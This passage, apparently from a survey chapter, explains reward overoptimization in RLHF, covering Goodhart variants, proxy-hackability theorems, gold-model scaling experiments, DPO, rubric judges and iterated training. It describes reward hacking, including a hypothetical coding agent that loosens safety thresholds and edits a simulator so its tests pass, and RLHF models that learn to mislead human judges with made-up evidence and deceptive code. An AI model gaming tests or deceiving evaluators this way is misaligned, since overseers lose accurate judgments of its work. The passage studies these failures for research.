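Heavy-tailed errors also spoil selection by score. When quality is standard normal and independent of the error, the expected quality of an answer with score u is minus the slope of the log density of scores at u. If the error is normal with a variance of 1, this is u/2, as before. If the density of errors falls off like 1/u⁴, it is about 4/u for large scores, so an answer that scores 40 has an expected quality of about 0.1, and one that scores 400 about 0.01. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal.

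Under these assumptions, true quality falls back to the starting policy's average but no lower. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit.

Capping the scores removes the heavy tail but can create other problems. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to distinguish gains or losses at the cap from even larger ones.

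A copier has no score to inflate, but its guarantee depends on how extreme the quality of an answer can be. If quality has a range of B instead of 1, Pinsker's bound becomes B√(δ/2). Suppose a copier matches the overseer except that one answer in 1,000 is something she would never write. Its KL divergence from her, in the direction that imitation training measures, is only 0.001 nats. That is close enough if the worst answer is a poor summary, but not if one answer can do unlimited damage.

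Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences of tokens. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would be over 13 nats from the Llama model, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The theorem requires enormous scores that a policy can reach while staying close to the original model. The search found no sign of these, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

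### When errors depend on the answer

The Reddit summaries got worse under stronger optimization, whereas they should have kept improving if reward-model errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the summaries most likely got worse because the errors depend on quality.

For jointly normal X and Z, allowing dependence changes the slope of expected quality to

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / Var(U)

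The slope is negative only if the covariance is below −Var(X), so that errors more than cancel the differences in quality. Higher scores would then go with lower quality even among ordinary answers, and checking those answers would reveal it. Quality can rise and then fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as scores increase.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which this happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality is standard normal. The judge makes no errors on answers with quality below −1 or above 1, but her errors on the middling answers in between have a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only answers that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because for every answer with quality above 3, about 37 middling answers score above 3 by mistake.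 The average never exceeds 1, however high the cutoff.

Even so, these answers are better than those of a model trained to copy the original policy, which would average 0. Optimization does worse than copying only if high scores go to worse-than-average answers. This happened when a checking program passed every answer containing the word "python".

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The version people usually quote is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the ways this can happen into four kinds. Garrabrant had earlier illustrated them with height as a measure of basketball ability:

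| Kind | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse |
| Extremal | Extreme scores come from unusual cases, where the old pattern doesn't hold | The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the score doesn't raise the goal | Someone takes up basketball to get taller |
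| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Hopeful players lie about their height |

Independent normal noise is the regressional kind. It happens with every imperfect measure, and Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign.

Extremal failures can arise because the measure was fitted to a limited range of cases, or because something actually changes outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In Garrabrant's mathematical example, a score and a goal are normally distributed and correlated, but only points within a large circle are possible. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, an answer that scores 3 is worth 2.4 on average. An answer that scores 4.9 is worth at most 1, and the only answer that scores 5 is worth 0, so a moderate search improves the result but an exhaustive search loses that gain.

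Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model could fail in the causal way. If informative answers tend to be long, it may learn to reward length, and optimization will then produce longer answers that are no more informative. They didn't expect adversarial failures in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might not extrapolate to models capable of doing so.

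A perfect copier reproduces length and informativeness together, in the overseer's usual proportions, and gives extreme answers only as often as she does. For an imperfect copier with quality between 0 and 1, the bound √(δ/2) applies to any departure, whatever its cause.

### Why safe proxies are rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They proved that if policies may act randomly, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless for training.

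Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice to clean or skip each room is fixed, but hackable if the robot can choose randomly. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and 1.9 true points.

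The general proof also uses mixtures. Suppose both rewards have the same best policy and the same worst one. Choosing between these two policies with a weighted coin can give any average reward in between. For any other policy, one weight matches its proxy reward and one matches its true reward. If these weights differ, a mixture with a weight halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, the two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. This version of the proof covers policies that can toss the coin once and stick with the result. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that choose afresh at every step.

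With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A proxy also fails the definition if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the loss is tiny and training would never reach either one. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict how often training does harm.

Imitating the overseer more closely can also lower quality, as with the block-stacking robot whose best copy of its teacher always failed. But the worst possible shortfall shrinks to zero as δ does, and no such result holds for raising a proxy reward.

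### Policies as points in a shape

Geometry helps explain why some proxies do harm and others don't. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies fill a many-sided solid, a polytope. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the policy that maximizes it lies at a corner.

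When the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, moving toward higher proxy reward almost always raises the true reward at first. Then the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. If the angle between the two rewards is small enough, both are highest at the same corner and no harm follows, but past a critical angle the proxy is highest at a different corner.

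Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, using proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That rate depends on their choice of environments and random rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

The geometry also gives a safe point to stop training. If the designer knows that the proxy is within θ degrees of the true reward, then any movement within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward. Training can stop when the remaining movement falls outside that range. This rule requires the designer to know θ, and it may stop training while the true reward is still rising.

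An imitator tries to match the overseer's frequencies, which are one point in the solid. If its frequencies differ from hers by a share ε of steps, its average reward per step is lower than hers by at most ε times the range of rewards, whatever the true reward is. Over a long task, compounding errors can make ε much larger than its error rate on her demonstrations.

### Very large spaces of outcomes

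In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how bad the result can be if an extremely capable agent maximizes a proxy over everything it could bring about. They focus on rewards that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a huge blackout rises.

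A designer could patch that loophole, but there may be too many others to list. To measure the difficulty, Marklund and colleagues calculate how many bits of information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to keep a perfect maximizer above a safety threshold V. They assume that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, and that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to how good they are. Then

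bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The small number v reflects the result of maximizing an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

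With V at 0.5 and v at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in groups that are equally good, and p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that p would stay tiny, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, which seems too strong. An agent that can rarely produce one exact future for a power grid can usually produce some future in which the grid runs normally. If a group is attainable half the time, the bound drops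 from 4 billion bits to 8.

Their theorem also requires a fixed proxy and an agent that fully understands its environment. For weaker optimization, they prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, an agent optimizing some proxy under a strong enough KL constraint does better than an agent that knows nothing.

A "catastrophe" in these results is worse than a failure to reach the best possible outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's later *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares an outcome with two reference points, the value if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase brings the value slightly below the first, whereas a catastrophe wipes out a large part of the difference between the two, which includes the benefits of past human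 work.

The theorem about bits doesn't apply to imitation, because a copier's training evaluates its actions and doesn't reward it for reaching any outcome. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the copier falls short of the overseer by at most √(2δ), where δ is the KL divergence over the whole run. This divergence adds up over the steps, so at 0.0001 nats per step, the bound is 0.14 for a 100-step task and 1.41 for a 10,000-step task. The largest possible shortfall is 2.

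## How has overoptimization been measured?

To measure overoptimization, an experimenter raises the proxy reward step by step and checks the true reward along the way. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges for the check, which takes many new comparisons for each point measured. Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of the judges, which made it practical to repeat the measurement across dozens of models.

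### The gold-model experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 policy, already trained on InstructGPT's human demonstrations, writes pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth of them for testing.
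3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learn to predict these preferences.
4. Best-of-n or PPO optimizes the policy against one of the proxies, and the gold model scores the results.

The labels contained no random errors, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores came from what the proxy had failed to learn about the gold model. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

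### Two curves and their peaks

Gold reward rose and then fell under both kinds of optimization. Gao and colleagues tried many formulas and settled on one for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly optimization produces gains, and β sets how quickly those gains diminish. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning.

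| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| All gains lost at d = | α / β | exp(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 standard deviations at 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, while reaching zero takes about 200 billion. Best-of-n can overoptimize, but it would take too many samples to be practical long before the whole gain is lost.

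The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted results it wasn't chosen to fit. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold reward accurately. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. When they fitted it to the early part of each run, it extrapolated well to the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing whole runs. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

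Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, gold reward would keep rising too, so they attribute its fall mostly to extremal failures, in which optimized answers are unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

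Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize, and the constants changed smoothly with size. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A small fall in β can move the peak a long way. If α is 1 and β drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20, and the gain at the peak grows from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, though the constants didn't change with the amount of data in a simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that a proxy's accuracy on new comparisons determines how much optimization it can withstand, whether that accuracy comes from size or from data.

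Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had thought a larger policy would find the proxy's faults sooner.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

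Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy score and gold reward. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other runs, though they warn that the result could depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some later developers of language models also leave it out.

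### Why KL can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning peaked and then declined at much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, but the higher divergence doesn't mean that it optimized harder against the reward model. Each update starts from the policy left by the last one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Much of that movement may be unrelated to the score. Suppose an answer has 100 places where the starting policy is equally likely to use either of two equally good synonyms. A policy that always picks the same one of each pair has moved 69 nats, and its answers are no better or worse. A policy that changes its answer to a yes-or-no question from an even split to 99% "yes" has moved only 0.64 nats, although readers would notice the change.

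The proxy score is a better common scale for comparing reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because both optimize it. Their gold reward curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaks higher.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO overoptimizes anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven settings of β, the strength of the pull toward the starting policy. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the ones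 in the dataset.

They tested two relatives of DPO as well. All three methods widen the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, but they push differently:

| Method | Loss for a gap of x | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−x)) | Always pushes for a wider gap |
| SLiC | The larger of 0 and 1 − x | Stops pushing once the gap reaches 1 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Pushes the gap toward exactly 1 |

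Win rates rose and then fell with KL divergence for all three. When the pull toward the starting policy was weak, the models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this, and its largest model showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models moved farthest from the starting policy and began to decline almost at once. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, but under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

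The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data give no reason to prefer one of Gao and colleagues' two formulas over the other.

Part of the decline in win rate came from length, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for longer answers in its data. Smaller models relied on length more. But the win rate still fell after correcting for length, and the correction may have made the fall worse, so the models were also overoptimizing something else.

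Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how much a finite set of comparisons leaves undetermined. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. They could each have a probability of 50%, or they could each be close to zero, with nearly all the probability on C, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

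### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues gave no rule for how the safe amount of optimization grows with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. The K half is the ceiling of σ√(2K) on what a KL budget can buy. The argument for the M half goes like this:

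1. Treat every possible answer as having a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each answer is relevant with probability p.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so about 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt.
3. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those yields average quality.
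4. The most a policy can do is pick the best of the 2pM answers, and the best of that many normal draws averages no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

Putting the halves together gives

gain ≤ σ√( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. A policy that picks the highest-ranked relevant answer gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) if its KL budget is large enough. When M is large, this is below the ceiling by a factor of about √2, because log √M is half of log M. The same growth holds for noisy labels, although it may take more data to appear.

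The test of the law used the 70-billion-parameter gold model from the experiment on noisy labels, with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, a Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers, which were paired into 300 comparisons. Prompts were added a few at a time, which raised M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. Each trained proxy was then used for best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples, and the highest gold reward at any n was recorded.

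They fitted four possible growth rules to these peaks. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but √(log M) and log M are harder to tell apart. With error-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%.

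Under the √(log M) rule, repeating the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

In practice, the KL budget should grow by as much as log(pM) does, because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify another 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, that means ten times as many samples, since its KL divergence is about log n − 1.

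The rule gives the rate of growth but not a starting value, because nobody has measured p. Even if p were 1, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit project would support a budget of only 11.8 nats. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, though some of that distance comes from changes during reinforcement learning that don't affect quality.

In the theory, optimizing past the budget wastes effort but can't lower the expected gold reward, because the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data. Real reward models are worse estimates, and Gao and colleagues' gold reward curves did fall. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights the 8,192 sampled answers by their proxy scores, and √(log M) fit about as well. They didn't train a policy, and they leave that and human preferences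 to future work.

### More accurate judges can train worse policies

A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons does not seem to determine how far a policy can be optimized against it before performance falls, so developers may have to train policies to choose a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the accuracy of DPO's implied rewards and the win rate among models of the same size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that higher accuracy can accompany worse results.

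One study examined reward models that judge creative writing by writing out a verdict in words. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts, some to answer immediately and others to reason first. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than those that answered immediately.

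The judges were then used to train policies by online DPO. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak. Its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 67% of the time. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others.

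Longer training could make a judge worse in the same way. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, but training against the earlier version produced a better policy. The immediate judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the difference between them.

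Training with larger judges usually produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Policy size had a less consistent effect than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

### Rubrics

For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, developers now often use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The gold curve still rises and then falls, even though explicit criteria might seem to leave less room for error.

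Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of health questions. Sonnet costs 20 times as much, so they could afford it only for these checks. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In the science domain, the score from the stronger judge fell almost 22 points from its peak, to about 46%.

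Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that always scores too high by the same amount would raise a curve without changing its shape, so the gap's growth is better evidence of exploitation than its size. To counter exploitation, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single criterion is always rewarded. In science, this raised the final score to about 53%, still about 17 points below its peak.

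Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation one criterion at a time. Every 25 steps, they collected the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and asked three frontier models from different companies to check them. The table gives the share that all three rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
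|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Before training, this judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger one on 92%. The two runs ended up much further apart than one would expect from that nine-point difference. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise under the weaker judge, which fits Gao and colleagues' result on policy size.

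On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a gold model. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then computed the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. This difference tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. The training judge's score did not help in deciding when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end.

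### Repeated rounds

All these experiments keep one reward model or judge throughout. Iterated RLHF trains a new one in every round, after collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same. Adding the gains from all the rounds gives

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

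The extra term, βd log k, moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. This can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down at some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, each adding comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 million and 160 million. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below its starting level past about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

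Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original imitator each round worked best. Some of that benefit comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so recent comparisons help even without additional data.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst, although it is closer to what the formula assumes. Once a policy had overoptimized, later rounds often failed to repair it. However, each round was long enough to go past its peak, and under the formula, many short rounds are better.

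Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can make overoptimization worse. The policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from, so exploiting an error can also produce data that reinforces it. In their simulation, a small reward model was continually retrained on its 50 most recent examples, all with correct scores. The policy improved at first, then drifted away from the best answer. Using a reward model with more capacity reduced the problem substantially.

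One proposed method adds a term to the policy's objective to account for the policy's effect on the next reward model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, another language model preferred the resulting answers to those of ordinary iterated RLHF 55% of the time, excluding ties. A version that used the correct preferences to compute the term won 63% of the time. The experiments are small, and keeping only recent examples probably makes collapse more likely. Wolf and colleagues' success with pooled data also suggests this.

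### The gold model is a stand-in too

A gold model can reveal only the proxy errors that it doesn't share. If both models overrate confident answers, both scores rise as the policy becomes more confident, and the experiment records an improvement. Shared errors are a real risk when the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, and the two models often come from the same family.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes letting water in and damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The second answer is better by the experiment's definition, although most people would say that the first is right and the second is wrong.

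Raychev and colleagues looked at the stories their gold model rated highest. In one setting, 94% of those from a policy trained by an immediate judge opened with the same line. They also had a larger Qwen3 model compare the two kinds of policy at their peaks. It chose the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking. The gold model also answers immediately, so it may share preferences with the immediate judges.

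Even a good judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that frontier models using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge, while those judging overall quality without the rubric preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

Another approach is to plant a known bias in the judge and study how the policy comes to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test system for doing this. Researchers then know what exploitation should look like, at least for the biases they thought to plant.

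Using human judges would remove the dependence on a gold model, and the curve from the Reddit summaries suggests that the rise and fall is not just an artifact of using one. But people can prefer an answer that only looks like what they want. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out this second source of overoptimization.

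## Which errors do trained models exploit in human and AI judges?

In the gold-model experiments, the gold score was right by definition, so a policy could exploit only the proxy's mistakes. Human judges also make mistakes, and AI judges learn some of these from people and add others. But finding a mistake in a judge doesn't show that training exploits it. To show that, a study has to compare the reward-trained policy with one trained only to imitate, and grade the two by a standard that doesn't share the judge's mistake, but few studies do both.

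### Length and style

Policies trained on reward usually write longer answers than policies trained by imitation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned by imitation, with reward models for three kinds of question. Then they compared the rewards of answers whose lengths were within 20 tokens of each other.

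| Task | Length before PPO, tokens | Length after PPO, tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, from WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On the web questions, nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The estimate that 2% came from other changes is rough, because few of the PPO policy's answers were as short as the imitator's. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, that share was 15%.

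Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for answers close to a target length, which they set above the imitator's average. On the web questions, AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting answers to the imitator's in 56% of comparisons, and preferred those from ordinary PPO in 58%. The longest of eight answers from the imitator won only 48% of the time, so training for length must have changed something besides length.

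Comparison with the imitation baseline shows that optimization lengthened the answers. It's less clear whether the extra length made them worse, because the AI judges may favor length too.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges for this kind of preference. They rewrote answers to be longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible, and compared the judges' choices with people's. Overall, the AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Four open reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time about lists, which people also liked. Three commercial models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the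 time.

Some of these preferences may start with human labels. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was a list, labelers picked the list 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred the more list-like version in 89.5% of the test pairs. The two sets of answers differ, so these figures don't measure exactly how much training exaggerated the preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train any policies against these judges, so they didn't show a policy exploiting the errors they found.

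### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with human judges, an imitation baseline and known correct answers. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The starting policies, each with 7 billion parameters, had learned to imitate existing arguments and reference programs.

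The models were then trained with PPO against one of three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

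The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, points | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
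| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that both models got wrong, so its figures don't result from the models failing on different problems. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance.

The reward-trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the imitator's, which sometimes switched from one answer to the other. Both policies produced made-up evidence, but the reward-trained policy's was more believable. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, so the students relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The imitator's program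 for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet it was easier to recognize as wrong.

Several checks support the conclusion that optimization caused the change. The judges spent as much time on the reward-trained policy's answers as on the imitator's. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result is barely statistically significant. When Wen and colleagues ran the same training with true correctness as the reward, correctness improved. The policy's remaining wrong answers also misled people far less often, so the problem lay in the rewards and not in PPO itself.

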